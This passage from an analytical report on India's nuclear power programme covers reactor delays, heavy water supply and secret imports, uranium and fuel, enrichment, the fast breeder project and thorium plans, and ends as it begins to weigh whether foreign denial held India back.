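Designers began work on a 500 MWe version in 1981, but the government approved hardly any new reactors between 1990 and 1997. The design eventually became Tarapur 3 and 4, at 540 MWe each. These were the best-run projects in the series. Managers ordered many components before the government had approved the money, a decision Vaidyanathan and Kale call bold. Construction took only five and a quarter years, and both units finished ahead of schedule at a reported cost of about $1,200 per kilowatt.

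India then moved on to a larger design, the 700 MWe PHWR, instead of repeating the 540. The new design uses the same main components but lets some of the coolant boil at the end of the tubes, and so draws more power from the core. Builders poured the first concrete for Kakrapar 3 in November 2010. The state-owned Nuclear Power Corporation of India (NPCIL) planned to reach the first chain reaction within five years, but it took almost ten. According to CAPS (2024), an Indian defence studies centre, fixing commissioning problems then took another three years. The reactor entered commercial operation in June 2023.

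Rajasthan 8, the fourth of the series, started its chain reaction on 30 November 2026, more than 15 years after construction began. World Nuclear News' *First criticality for Indian plant* (2026) reports that NPCIL expects commercial operation by the end of March 2027, which would give the company 25 operational reactors with a total capacity of 9,480 MW.

The table uses Vaidyanathan and Kale's dates for the reactors up to Kaiga. For the 700 MWe units, it shows the delay in reaching a first chain reaction.

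| Reactors | Size of each | Achieved | Against plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan 2 | 220 MWe | 1981 | 9 years late |
| Madras 1 and 2 | 220 MWe | 1984, 1986 | 11 years late |
| Narora 1 and 2 | 220 MWe | 1991, 1992 | 11 years late |
| Kakrapar 1 and 2 | 220 MWe | 1993, 1995 | 3–4 years late |
| Kaiga 1 and 2 | 220 MWe | 2000 | 5 years late |
| Tarapur 4 and 3 | 540 MWe | 2005, 2006 | 5–7 months early |
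| Kakrapar 3 | 700 MWe | July 2020 | Nearly 5 years late |
| Kakrapar 4 | 700 MWe | December 2023 | Nearly 8 years late |
| Rajasthan 7 | 700 MWe | September 2024 | 8 years late |
| Rajasthan 8 | 700 MWe | November 2026 | 10 years late |

The embargo can't explain the last four rows, because construction of those reactors began after the Nuclear Suppliers Group reopened trade with India in 2008. The World Nuclear Association lists other causes: Indian manufacturers delivered steam generators and other equipment late, money was short, and suppliers held back because a 2010 law exposed them to claims after an accident. Vaidyanathan and Kale think India should have ordered a fleet of 540 MWe units straight after Tarapur, which would have kept its factories busy with a design they already knew.

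### Heavy water, from shortage to export

India had planned its heavy water plants before the 1974 test. In 1971, Indira Gandhi told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, that the reactors planned by 1980 would require capacity of nearly 400 tonnes a year. India then had capacity for 14 tonnes a year, at Nangal, and had approved plants at Baroda, Tuticorin and Kota that would add about 230. It relied on foreign firms for much of this work. The Heavy Water Board's *Historical Milestone* page lists contracts with Gelpra for Baroda in 1969 and Tuticorin in 1971, and with Uhde, a German firm, for a fourth plant at Talcher in 1972.

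The heavy water plants ran badly. Baroda started up in 1977 and had an explosion that December. *Production of Heavy Water* (1982), a ministerial answer to the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house, gives the combined design capacity of Nangal, Baroda and Tuticorin as about 152 tonnes a year. They produced 20 tonnes in 1979, 27 in 1980 and 51, a third of capacity, in 1981. The minister expected the programme's cumulative demand to rise from 428 tonnes in March 1983 to 1,550 five years later. He attributed the delays at Kota and Talcher to difficult technology, late equipment from Indian and foreign suppliers, remote sites and labour disputes.

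Canada's withdrawal had interrupted work on the Kota plant, but the process used there is the one that can most fairly be called Indian. BARC had run a pilot plant for it, according to the Heavy Water Board's *Historical Background*, and India used the same process again at Manuguru, in what is now Telangana. Kota entered commercial operation in 1985 and Manuguru in 1991. Between those dates, India also opened plants at Thal and Hazira, which used the ammonia process of the older foreign-built plants.

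These four plants ended the shortage. In April 1994 India contracted to sell 100 tonnes to South Korea's state power company, and it delivered the water in May 1998, the month of its second series of nuclear tests. Wisconsin Project's *India Moves from Smuggling to Exporting Heavy Water* puts the price at nearly $23 million and estimates India's annual output in the mid-1990s at 366 tons. That estimate is based partly on design capacity, and the true figure is secret. A minister later gave the Lok Sabha the capacities of the six plants then operating, which total about 490 tonnes a year, but would not disclose production because heavy water is a strategic material. Kota and Manuguru account for just over half of that capacity.

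Three of the older plants, Baroda, Tuticorin and Talcher, now make solvents and other chemicals for the Department of Atomic Energy. India still has surplus heavy water. The department's *Domestic Expansion of Heavy Water Production* (2024), a parliamentary answer, reports that India exported about 187 tonnes in three years and plans to expand the Manuguru, Kota and Hazira plants to supply future reactors. Vaidyanathan and Kale estimate that India took nearly 30 years to become self-sufficient.

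### The secret purchases of the 1980s

India could have bought heavy water openly during the shortage, and did so for the Rajasthan reactors. The Soviet Union was willing to sell, but only under safeguards, so any reactor that used its water would have to accept inspection. India wanted to keep the Madras reactors and Dhruva, a large new research reactor at Trombay, free of inspection so that it could use their plutonium for weapons if it chose. The Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb* says that India left a finished reactor at Madras idle for two years in the early 1980s because importing water for it would have restricted it to peaceful use. The shortage therefore resulted partly from India's own choice, not only from suppliers' restrictions.

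In a 1986 article in Foreign Policy, Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project calculated that when Madras 1 started in 1983, India was 68 tonnes short of heavy water that it could legally use in an uninspected reactor. The shortfall may have had an innocent explanation. Rajasthan 1 was shut because of leaks, and about 150 tonnes of its water was free of safeguards. Indira Gandhi had said that Madras 1 started with 140 tonnes of "upgraded" water, meaning water that engineers had collected from leaks and purified.

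In August 1985, India started Madras 2, which needed 250 tonnes of heavy water, and Dhruva, which needed 78. This brought India's shortfall of unsafeguarded heavy water to 293 tonnes. Using all the heavy water legally and physically available from Rajasthan 1 would still have left India about 150 tonnes short, and Milhollin put the largest credible error in the estimates at 60 tonnes. The article concluded that India had either diverted safeguarded heavy water or secretly imported some, probably from China. Both countries denied it.

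Later evidence supports the claim that India secretly imported heavy water, but changes the list of sources. In 1988 Norway confirmed that a German company had diverted 15 tons of Norwegian heavy water in 1983. Milhollin (1988), in *Germany's Heavy Water Laundry*, also traced 6.8 tons of Soviet heavy water that the same company had put on flights destined for India in 1985. The Wisconsin Project later obtained shipping declarations, company audits and diplomatic cables about the broker, Alfred Hempel, and used them to count at least 80 tons of Soviet heavy water and 26.5 tons of Norwegian heavy water between 1983 and 1989. Milhollin's 1986 article had ruled out the Soviet Union as a source because Moscow kept strictly to its export rules. The Soviet government may still have been following those rules, since Nuclear Weapon Archive says none of the supplier countries knew where Hempel's shipments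 were going.

Most of this research comes from Milhollin and his organisation, but two official sources, Norway's confirmation and a 1988 report by India's government auditor, support it. The report put total Indian production from 1978 to 1986 at about 190 tons. The four uninspected reactors needed about 600. If Nuclear Weapon Archive is right that China supplied 60 tonnes, the secret shipments add up to about 165, less than half of the gap. Water from Rajasthan 1 and Nangal's earlier output could have filled some of the rest. India still denies secretly importing any heavy water, which is hard to believe given the shipping records. It had joined neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the suppliers' group, so buying the water broke no international commitment of its own, though diverting safeguarded water would have.

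### Poor ore and home-made fuel

A 220 MWe PHWR uses about 45 tonnes of uranium dioxide a year, and a 700 MWe unit about 125. India has had to get this uranium from very poor ore. The World Nuclear Association gives the grade at Jaduguda, the oldest mine, as 0.05–0.06% uranium, so miners have to extract and crush at least 1,700 tonnes of rock for each tonne of uranium. Vaidyanathan and Kale give a higher but still low figure of about 0.15% for Indian ore in general.

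For 40 years India had one main uranium mill, at Jaduguda in the eastern state of Jharkhand. Its capacity of 200 tonnes of uranium a year is enough for about five 220 MWe reactors, but by the end of 2000 India had twelve PHWRs. In the 1990s operators ran many reactors at reduced power because uranium was short. A second mill, at Turamdih, opened only in 2008, during a worse shortage.

The biggest find was at Tummalapalle in Andhra Pradesh, which by 2017 accounted for about half of India's known uranium. The ore is carbonate rock, which doesn't suit the usual acid treatment, so Indian engineers used an alkaline method for the first time. Production began in 2012. Elsewhere India has known deposits that it can't mine. In Meghalaya, in the north-east, the state government cancelled the lease of India's state-owned mining company in 2016, and the company closed its office there two years later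 after local people assaulted three officials who were collecting samples.

Reports of Indian uranium output sometimes confuse mining with fuel making. The World Nuclear Association cites a report of record domestic production of 1,252 tonnes in 2015, but notes that actual production was only 385 tonnes of uranium. The Economic Times' *India registers record production of nuclear fuel* (2015) suggests the figures differ because the 1,252 tonnes were finished fuel bundles, and India was by then importing uranium to put in them.

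The bundles came from the Nuclear Fuel Complex at Hyderabad, which for decades made the fuel for every Indian PHWR. It also makes fuel for the two old American reactors at Tarapur, but from imported enriched uranium. After the 1974 test the complex couldn't easily buy specialised machines, so its engineers developed their own equipment for rolling tubes, baking pellets and welding. The complex can now make about 1,500 tonnes of PHWR fuel a year.

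India approved a second fuel plant, at Kota, in 2014, and it started operating in May 2026. According to World Nuclear News' *Second Indian fuel cycle complex gets operating licence*, it can make 500 tonnes of fuel a year, enough for four of India's 700 MWe reactors.

### Reactor parts from Indian firms

A PHWR needs steam generators, pumps, a calandria and turbines, though it has no large pressure vessel. Indian engineering companies learned to make most of these parts. Larsen & Toubro supplied the steam generators for Kakrapar 3 and 4, won the order for Rajasthan 7 and 8 in 2009, and later got a $135 million contract for much of the turbine plant at Rajasthan. The state-owned Bharat Heavy Electricals has the orders for steam generators and turbines for the next 700 MWe units, at Gorakhpur and Kaiga.

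Vaidyanathan and Kale say that manufacturers lacked orders more than skill. A firm had to set up a special clean workshop to make a few parts for one or two reactors, then wait years for the next job. Many firms declined, and the rest charged a lot. A company that had bid for one reactor often did not bid for the next, so a new one had to learn the work from the beginning. They recommend ordering six or seven reactors at once. India adopted this approach in 2017, when the cabinet approved ten 700 MWe units together.

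India long imported some reactor parts, including the thin tubes inside a steam generator that separate the reactor's heavy water from the ordinary water that drives the turbine. The Hyderabad complex now makes these tubes and is the only Indian supplier. Its twelfth set, finished in September 2026, took 81 days, down from 181 at first, according to World Nuclear News' *Multiple milestones for India's nuclear projects* (2026).

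### Enrichment, a late and small addition

India worked on uranium enrichment from the 1970s, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *India's New Uranium Enrichment Plant in Karnataka*. The atomic energy department decided in 1982 to build a classified demonstration plant. A pilot plant at Trombay reportedly started in 1985, and a larger one, the Rare Materials Plant near Mysore in southern India, around 1990.

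The Mysore plant seems too small to have been India's response to the loss of American enriched fuel for Tarapur, also in the early 1980s. The World Nuclear Association says that the plant could not supply even the two small Tarapur reactors, which went on using imported fuel. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* page says that India is believed to use its enrichment programme mainly to make fuel for nuclear submarines, and assumes that the product is 30–45% uranium-235, about ten times the level in ordinary power-reactor fuel. Nuclear Weapon Archive suggests that India was instead responding to Pakistan's evident success with enrichment at the time.

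Analysts measure enrichment capacity in separative work units (SWU) a year, the amount of separation a plant can do in that time. The World Nuclear Association reports that India is apparently expanding the Mysore plant to about 25,000 SWU a year. In 2011 India announced a much larger plant at Chitradurga, also in Karnataka, for civil and naval use. Construction had not begun by mid-2015, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials still describes the plant as planned. Neither plant is under international safeguards. Wadhwa (2026), in a brief for an Indian defence institute, warns that military experience won't carry over easily, because a commercial reactor fleet's enrichment needs are orders of magnitude larger.

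India may need that capacity sooner than the original PHWR plan implied. The 700 MWe design allows up to 40% of the fuel to be slightly enriched, to about 1.1% uranium-235, which would roughly triple the energy from each tonne. India expects to import this fuel at first. It also plans its own 900 MWe light-water reactor, which would need enriched fuel and a forged pressure vessel. India chose the PHWR to avoid needing either. Larsen & Toubro and NPCIL's joint forge at Hazira would make the vessel.

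### How much of it was Indian?

| Part of the programme | Copied or bought abroad | Designed or developed in India |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor design | Canadian design for Rajasthan 1 and 2, and most of Madras | 220 MWe design from Narora onward; 540 and 700 MWe designs |
| Reactor parts | Most of Rajasthan 1; steam generator tubes until recently | Most heavy components from Madras onward |
| Heavy water plants | Technology for six of eight plants | Process used at Kota and Manuguru |
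| Heavy water itself | American and Soviet water bought openly; Soviet, Norwegian and probably Chinese water bought secretly | Output sufficient for India's needs, and for export, from the 1990s |
| Fuel | Enriched uranium for Tarapur; natural uranium since 2009 | Natural-uranium fuel, and much of the machinery to make it |

Tellis (2024), in *Reclaiming the Promise of Nuclear Power in India*, sees a tension between two claims that the programme's defenders usually make, that foreign denial caused its long delays and that it has always been self-reliant. If losing foreign help set India back by years, India had been depending on that help. Tellis accepts that the denial did real harm, and gives the engineers full credit for what they designed after 1974, including the scaling up of reactors from 220 to 700 MWe.

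The objection is strongest for the reactors up to Madras, which used a Canadian design and ran partly on heavy water that India obtained through a German broker. It is much weaker for Narora and its successors. They are still the same basic type of reactor that Canada sold to India in the 1960s, but Indian engineers changed the shutdown systems, emergency cooling and containment, and more than tripled the output. France and Japan also started with American light-water designs and adapted them, and few people would call their later reactors American.

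## How far have India's breeder reactors and thorium plans got?

India has one small test breeder, running since 1985, and one large breeder, the 500 MWe Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor (PFBR) at Kalpakkam, which started its first chain reaction on 6 April 2026. By early December 2026 neither the operator nor the government had announced that the PFBR was supplying the grid. India has no power reactor that runs mainly on thorium and is not building one. Seventy-two years after Bhabha presented the three-stage programme, nearly all of India's nuclear electricity still comes from uranium. The main obstacle is that India separates plutonium too slowly to start many breeders.

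### Why thorium comes last

Thorium is not fissile, so no amount of it can sustain a chain reaction by itself. When an atom of natural thorium absorbs a neutron, it becomes thorium-233, which soon decays into protactinium-233. Within 27 days, half of the protactinium decays into uranium-233, which is fissile. Almost no uranium-233 occurs in nature, so the first neutrons have to come from uranium-235 or plutonium.

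If a protactinium atom absorbs another neutron during the 27-day wait for it to decay, it ends up as uranium-234, which is not fissile, and the reactor has wasted both the atom and the neutron. Vaidyanathan and Kale list this among the problems India has yet to solve.

The order of the stages depends on how many neutrons each fuel releases. To replace the fuel it burns, a reactor needs more than two neutrons for each one its fuel absorbs: one to split the next atom, one to convert an atom of thorium or uranium-238, and a margin for those that escape or are absorbed by steel and coolant. With slow neutrons, uranium-233 releases about 2.3, while plutonium-239 releases about 2.1, which leaves too little margin. With fast neutrons, plutonium's figure rises to nearly 2.5. Plutonium therefore breeds best in a fast reactor, which has no moderator to slow the neutrons, while uranium-233 suits a reactor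 that has one.

The second-stage breeders burn the PHWRs' plutonium inside a blanket of uranium-238, which captures stray neutrons and turns into more plutonium. Once there are enough breeders, operators replace some of the blanket with thorium and collect uranium-233 for the third stage.

India's breeders are meant to multiply its plutonium before it turns to thorium. India could skip them and mix its plutonium with thorium now, but a thorium reactor would at best roughly replace the fissile material it used, so the fleet could never grow much beyond what the first batch of plutonium could start.

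### Uranium and thorium in tonnes

Bhabha's case rested on India having more than ten times as much thorium as known uranium. The ratio is now a little over two to one. A minister told the Lok Sabha in August 2026 that India had established 442,800 tonnes of uranium oxide in the ground, in an answer reprinted in Aviation & Defence Universe's *Parliament question prototype fast breeder reactor* (2026). That is about 375,000 tonnes of uranium. Official estimates from the early 2010s put thorium oxide at 963,000 tonnes, or about 846,000 tonnes of thorium.

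The change comes mostly from exploration. Vaidyanathan and Kale say the uranium figure was below 100,000 tonnes of oxide two decades before they wrote. They repeat the usual estimate that domestic uranium can support about 10 GWe of PHWRs, which fits the old resource better than the new one. A 700 MWe PHWR uses about 110 tonnes of uranium a year, or 157 tonnes per gigawatt. At that rate, the old resource would run 10 GWe for about 54 years, and the new one would run 60 GWe for 40 years.

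That calculation assumes that India could mine and recover all of it, which it can't, because much of the ore is low-grade and some lies where local people have refused mines. Even so, the scarcity that justified the programme in 1954 is less severe than its defenders usually suggest, though 60 GWe is still well short of the government's target of 100 GWe by 2047.

Breeders would get much more energy from the uranium, because they can eventually split most of the uranium-238 that PHWRs leave behind. Vaidyanathan and Kale estimate that the leftover uranium from PHWR fuel could support up to 300 GWe for about a century. If they are right, India would have no urgent need for thorium once its breeders succeeded. Without successful breeders, it would have no large supply of uranium-233 to start the third stage, so breeders matter far more than thorium for the rest of this century.

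### Not enough plutonium

A breeder reactor needs an initial supply of plutonium, which India gets by reprocessing spent PHWR fuel. The 1964 plant at Trombay could reprocess 30 tonnes a year. Vaidyanathan and Kale list a 100-tonne plant at Tarapur from 1979 and two more of the same size at Kalpakkam, which gives the four plants a combined design capacity of 330 tonnes a year.

India reprocesses about 115 tonnes of spent fuel a year, yielding about 400 kg of plutonium, according to the World Nuclear Association. The Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor (PFBR) alone will need about that much, so nothing would be left to start a second breeder even if no plutonium went to weapons.

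India has plenty of spent fuel to reprocess. The 115 tonnes is roughly what one 700 MWe PHWR discharges in a year. By Vaidyanathan and Kale's fuel figures, all of India's PHWRs running at full power would discharge about 1,200 tonnes a year, containing around four tonnes of plutonium. India is therefore separating about a tenth of the plutonium its reactors make.

A 600-tonne plant under construction at Tarapur would, at the same yield, produce about two tonnes of plutonium a year, enough for five reactors the size of the PFBR. Vaidyanathan and Kale want India to speed up its construction. Their rough calculations show that plutonium could run short, and they cite an earlier analysis by Tongia and Arunachalam that examined the problem at length.

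The PFBR's spent fuel needs a separate reprocessing plant because it contains far more plutonium than PHWR fuel. That plant was supposed to open at Kalpakkam in 2014. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026) cites a parliamentary committee that now expects it to open in December 2029. Until then, the plutonium bred in the PFBR will stay in used fuel and blanket assemblies, and the plutonium for every fresh load must come from the PHWRs. The reactor will therefore reduce India's stock of separated plutonium for its first few years.

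### The test breeder

India's first breeder, the Fast Breeder Test Reactor at Kalpakkam, was a joint project with France. It is designed to produce 40 MW of heat and 13.2 MW of electricity. French engineers supplied the know-how, and Indian firms made nearly 90% of the components.

France was also supposed to supply the fuel, uranium enriched to 85%, but that deal collapsed after the 1974 nuclear test. India had no enriched uranium, so its engineers took plutonium from the heavy-water research reactors and made a mixed carbide of plutonium and natural uranium. No country had run a fast reactor on such fuel. The reactor started in 1985 and has used the carbide fuel ever since. Vaidyanathan and Kale call this "a case of competency of our scientists when pushed to the wall", and it is one of the clearest cases of supplier denial leading India to develop something new.

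The test breeder ran for decades with a small core at a fraction of its design power, and reached the full 40 MW only in 2022. Engineers could still use it for experiments, and in 1998 and 1999 they tested the zirconium alloys used in PHWR pressure tubes. Its neutron flux was about ten times that of a PHWR, so a few weeks of exposure could stand in for a much longer period in a power reactor. In June 2026 the department opened a plant there that uses the reactor's heat to make hydrogen, according to World Nuclear News' *India inaugurates nuclear-powered hydrogen production facility* (2026).

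### The PFBR, 2003 to 2026

The state company BHAVINI owns the Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor (PFBR). The government approved the reactor in 2003 at a cost of 34.92 billion rupees, with completion due in September 2010, according to the Department of Atomic Energy's parliamentary answer *‘BHAVINI’ Fast Breeder Reactor* (2021). Construction started in October 2004. Nuclear News' *India’s PFBR attains criticality at last* (2026) says that in 2008, with the reactor vessel in place, the department expected the PFBR to operate in 2011 and planned to have five more breeders running by 2020.

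A fast reactor can't use water as a coolant, because water slows neutrons. The PFBR uses liquid sodium, and 1,750 tonnes of it arrived in 2014. By June 2015 BHAVINI had finished building the reactor and was waiting for the regulator's permission to fill it with sodium. Crews began loading the core almost nine years later, in March 2024, with Prime Minister Narendra Modi watching. They started with control rods and blanket assemblies, and began loading the fuel only in October 2025.

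Officials repeatedly announced dates only a year or two away. *Another delay for India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2025) is the source for the 2023 and 2024 entries, and a ministerial answer (Government of India, 2025) is the source for the August 2025 dates.

| When officials gave the date | What they expected |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Completion by September 2010 |
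| 2008 | Operation in 2011 |
| March 2020 | Commissioning in December 2021 |
| December 2021 | Completion in October 2022 |
| March 2023 | Commissioning in 2024 |
| December 2024 | Commissioning by the end of 2025 |
| August 2025 | Criticality by March 2026, full power by December 2026 |
| August 2026 | Commissioning in March 2027 |

The reactor finally went critical on 6 April 2026, less than a week after the March deadline promised the previous August. World Nuclear News' *First criticality for Indian fast breeder reactor* repeats the government's explanation for the long delay, "first-of-a-kind technological issues" during commissioning. Nuclear News also cites supply problems, regulatory requirements and the late fuel-cycle plant. Most of the delay came after the Nuclear Suppliers Group reopened trade with India in 2008. The reopening did little for the PFBR because suppliers may sell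 only to plants under IAEA safeguards, and India keeps the reactor outside them.

Some of the technical difficulty comes from the sodium, which is opaque, so operators cannot see while moving fuel. The Indira Gandhi Centre for Atomic Research at Kalpakkam, which designed the reactor, built an ultrasonic imaging tool to locate mechanisms under the sodium and a robotic vehicle to inspect welds in the hot gap between the reactor vessels. Indian firms made nearly 90% of the equipment, the same share as for the test breeder, but this time to an Indian design.

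A reactor produces very little power when it first reaches criticality. Engineers then raise the output step by step, test the reactor at each level, and connect the turbine to the grid. DT Next's *BHAVINI seeks transmission line operation before PFBR deadline* reported in May 2026 that the operator planned to start sending power in December. The operator was also trying to get two transmission lines into service, which the reactor needed as a backup electricity supply for safety. Both lines were live at the reactor's end but disconnected at the Kancheepuram substation because of a commercial dispute.

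In August a minister told the Rajya Sabha that commissioning was due in March 2027, more than 16 years after the original date. The reply, reprinted by Aviation & Defence Universe, describes the cost as "under revision". The parliamentary committee had already put the cost at 81.81 billion rupees, 2.3 times the original figure.

### How fast could breeders multiply?

A breeder's doubling time is the time it takes to produce enough surplus plutonium to start a second reactor like itself. The World Nuclear Association's estimate is about ten years for breeders that use metal fuel. If the PFBR's 0.5 GWe arrives in 2027, and bred plutonium then doubles capacity every ten years with no other source of growth, breeders would supply 2 GWe in 2047, when India wants 100 GWe of nuclear power. They would reach 32 GWe in 2087.

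More plutonium from the first stage would speed this up. If India reprocessed all its spent PHWR fuel, it could fuel roughly ten reactors of the PFBR's size, or 5 GWe. Growing from 5 GWe to 32 GWe takes about 27 years at the same doubling time. Building reprocessing plants now would therefore save more time than any likely improvement in the breeders.

But the ten-year figure doesn't apply to the PFBR, which burns a mixed oxide of uranium and plutonium. According to Vaidyanathan and Kale, an oxide-fuelled breeder makes about 1.1 atoms of fissile material for each one it consumes, a carbide-fuelled one 1.2 to 1.4, and a metal-fuelled one 1.4 to 1.5. Oxide fuel therefore yields a fifth to a quarter of the surplus that metal does, so other things being equal, a doubling that takes ten years with metal would take 40 or 50 with oxide. A fleet of PFBRs could hardly grow from its own plutonium.

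India plans to move to metal fuel later. This fuel would need a different kind of reprocessing that separates the materials in molten salt instead of acid. Vaidyanathan and Kale say that India has worked on this for nearly a decade without getting far towards a full-scale plant.

In the 2000s the department made far more optimistic projections, with nuclear capacity reaching about 275 GWe by the early 2050s, nearly all of it from metal-fuelled breeders. In 2009 the physicist M. V. Ramana and J. Y. Suchitra argued that the department had not properly allowed for the years that plutonium spends outside a reactor while spent fuel cools, is reprocessed and is made into new fuel. India has fallen even further behind the projections than their criticism implied. It has no metal-fuelled power breeder and has not started building a second breeder of any kind.

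The next two breeder reactors would be 500 MWe units beside the PFBR. Construction World's *India Expands Nuclear Power Capacity* reports that the government has authorised preparatory work and that officials would ask for construction money once the PFBR had gone critical. If they get the money and construction takes half as long as the PFBR took, the new reactors will start up in the late 2030s.

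### Are breeders worth the cost and risk?

The atomic energy department still relies on Bhabha's argument about reserves, and says a closed fuel cycle, in which plants recycle spent fuel, makes the most of both uranium and thorium. The Press Information Bureau's *A New Chapter in India's Nuclear Journey* (2026), a government account, says India will become the second country, after Russia, to operate a commercial fast breeder.

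That distinction can also count against the plan. Countries have built about 20 fast reactors since the 1950s, but only three were operating at the end of 2019. Their combined capacity was 1.4 GWe, compared with 284 GWe for ordinary pressurised-water reactors. Early interest in breeders came from fear that uranium would run out. Prospectors then found large deposits in Canada, Australia, Kazakhstan and elsewhere, and most governments lost interest.

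India had a better reason to persist with breeders when it could not buy uranium freely. Since 2008 it has been able to import uranium for its safeguarded reactors, so the remaining argument for breeders is that suppliers might cut it off again. Vaidyanathan and Kale raise this worry, which is fair given the history of Tarapur. A stockpile would address it more directly. Ten years of fuel for all of India's PHWRs is about 12,000 tonnes of uranium, which would cost roughly $2.6 billion at $80 a pound of oxide. It would be available immediately, unlike a breeder fleet, which needs half a century to grow.

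The PFBR's cost is not as bad as its overrun suggests. At the committee's figure, it is about 164 million rupees per megawatt, almost exactly the same as the latest official cost of Rajasthan 7 and 8, two ordinary PHWRs. This comparison understates the PFBR's relative cost, because BHAVINI spent much of the money before 2015, when a rupee bought more, and the figure may still rise. A breeder also needs its own reprocessing and fuel plants. But the PHWRs overran nearly as badly despite being a mature design, so India's trouble with large projects probably explains part of the PFBR's cost.

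The main safety concerns are the sodium coolant and the physics of the core. Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, and only the thin walls of the steam-generator tubes keep the two apart. In a large fast reactor, the chain reaction can also speed up if sodium boils away from the middle of the core, whereas losing the water from an ordinary pressurised-water reactor slows it down. Ramana and Ashwin Kumar argued in 2008 that the PFBR's designers had based the containment's strength on too mild an accident. The designers rely on two independent shutdown systems and cooling circuits that work without pumps to make a severe accident very unlikely.

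No operating record can settle that argument yet. Four decades of work with the test breeder show that Indian staff can handle sodium, but the PFBR is more than thirty times as powerful, and its core behaves differently when sodium boils. The critics' case on growth is much stronger, because anyone can check it by adding up quantities of plutonium.

### Why large-scale thorium use is decades away

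The department's scientists expect large-scale thorium use after 2070. Officials have told parliament that it would come three to four decades after breeders with a short doubling time enter commercial operation. The PFBR does not have a short doubling time, so the three to four decades have not started. If metal-fuelled breeders were in service in the late 2030s, which looks optimistic, large-scale thorium use would follow in the 2070s.

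India is delaying large-scale thorium use partly because a breeder has a limited number of spare neutrons. A neutron that converts thorium into uranium-233 cannot also convert uranium-238 into plutonium, which is the better fuel for starting another fast breeder. Introducing thorium early would therefore slow the growth of the breeder fleet when growth matters most. Under the plan in the August 2026 answer to the Lok Sabha, large-scale thorium use comes "only after adequate capacity" of breeders is in place. The PFBR's blanket is uranium-238 for now, though its design allows for thorium later.

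### What India has done with thorium

India has used small amounts of thorium in reactors for decades. Scientists at Trombay irradiated thorium rods in the CIRUS reactor and developed laboratory methods for separating the uranium-233 this produced. They fuelled small experimental reactors with it, and then Kamini, which started at Kalpakkam in 1996. Kamini produces only 30 kilowatts of heat and no electricity. Engineers use its neutrons to take images of fast-reactor fuel and of parts for the space programme. Kamini shows that India can make and handle uranium-233 fuel, though its core needs well under a kilogram.

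Power reactors have burned thorium too. In a PHWR full of fresh fuel, the middle of the core tends to run too hot, so operators put in some bundles that absorb neutrons. India used thorium bundles for this in several new reactors from the 1990s, beginning at Kakrapar. Engineers gained experience of making thorium fuel and of how it behaves under irradiation, but uranium supplied nearly all the power.

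The Advanced Heavy Water Reactor, a 300 MWe design, was supposed to be the next step. It keeps the PHWR's heavy-water moderator and pressure tubes, but the tubes are vertical and are cooled by ordinary boiling water that circulates without pumps. It would burn thorium mixed with plutonium and with uranium-233, and get more than half its power from thorium. It would still need a regular supply of plutonium from outside the reactor, so it would compete with the breeders for India's scarcest nuclear material.

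In late 2008 India's nuclear power company said it would begin site work for the thorium reactor in 2009. The reactor appeared again in the five-year plan for 2012 to 2017, but the cabinet didn't mention it or the next two breeders when it approved ten pressurised heavy water reactors (PHWRs) in May 2017. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported in 2025 that the design was still undergoing peer review. The World Nuclear Association lists the reactor as "proposed", with a question mark beside the site.

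### Thorium with imported enriched uranium

Some Indian scientists now want to use thorium without waiting for the breeders. The best-known advocate is Anil Kakodkar, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. They would mix thorium with uranium enriched to between 5% and 20% and load the mixture into existing PHWRs. Neutrons from the uranium-235 turn some of the thorium into uranium-233, much of which splits before operators remove the fuel bundle.

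Clean Core Thorium Energy, an American company, has developed a fuel of this kind called ANEEL and tested samples in a reactor at Idaho National Laboratory. In 2025 the US Department of Energy authorised the company to share the technology with India. The company expects each bundle to produce several times as much energy as a bundle of natural uranium, so a reactor would need far fewer bundles and leave much less spent fuel. India had already explored a similar mixture in a version of the Advanced Heavy Water Reactor that it announced in 2009.

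This is the quickest way to get useful amounts of energy from thorium, because it needs no breeders or other new reactors and, at first, no reprocessing. Uranium-233 would also build up in the spent fuel, and India could separate it later. The physics is sound, but regulators would have to confirm that a PHWR designed for natural uranium can be controlled safely with a much more concentrated fuel.

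India would have to import the enriched uranium, since its enrichment plant near Mysore is too small even for Tarapur's needs. Few plants sell uranium enriched to nearly 20%, so India would have less choice of supplier than it has for natural uranium. If deliveries stopped, a PHWR could go back to natural uranium, which Tarapur could not do, so the risk is smaller than the one India took with Tarapur in 1963. But the thorium programme was meant to free India from foreign fuel, and this version would add a new kind of foreign fuel to reactors that can run without it.

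## Did the denial hold India back or make it self-reliant?

Denial mostly held India back, though by less than its officials have often said. India had decided to build its own reactors years before the 1974 nuclear test, and the work was already running late when the suppliers left. Their departure added roughly three to four years to Madras 1, the first reactor India built without a foreign partner. From 2003 until about 2009, denial also kept India from importing uranium for most of its reactors when its own mines fell short. But it pushed Indian firms to learn some skills they had planned to buy.

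### Two claims and how to test them

One claim is that denial created India's nuclear industry, because India would otherwise have kept buying reactors, parts and fuel and never learned to make them. The other is that denial delayed by decades an industry India had already planned.

Many people think denial both held India back and made it self-reliant. Anil Kakodkar, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission who took part in the 1974 and 1998 tests, writes in *How India's autonomous pursuit helped it gain nuclear capability against all odds* that denial "disrupted and considerably delayed" nuclear power but strengthened the self-reliant programme. Both claims can be true, since learning to make something takes longer than buying it, but they have different implications. If denial created the industry, India should have started making its own equipment only after 1974, and should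 have stayed dependent wherever it could still buy. If denial caused the delay, projects should have been roughly on time before 1974, and the parts that arrived late should be the ones that suppliers withheld.

The physicist M. V. Ramana suggests a third possibility, that the programme would have missed its targets anyway. In *Nuclear Power in India: Failed Past, Dubious Future* (2006), he argues that sanctions let the atomic energy department present any routine advance as a heroic success against foreign opposition, and blame any failure on it.

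### Targets and results

The table compares official forecasts of nuclear capacity with what India had by the target date. The figures come from Ramana and two parliamentary reports, the Public Accounts Committee's *Madras Atomic Power Project* (1989) and the Standing Committee on Energy's *Nuclear Power Generation* (2002). The last result is the government auditors' figure for PHWRs plus the capacity of Tarapur's two American reactors.

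| Forecast made | Target | Capacity reached | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 8,000 MWe by 1980–81 | 640 MWe | 8% |
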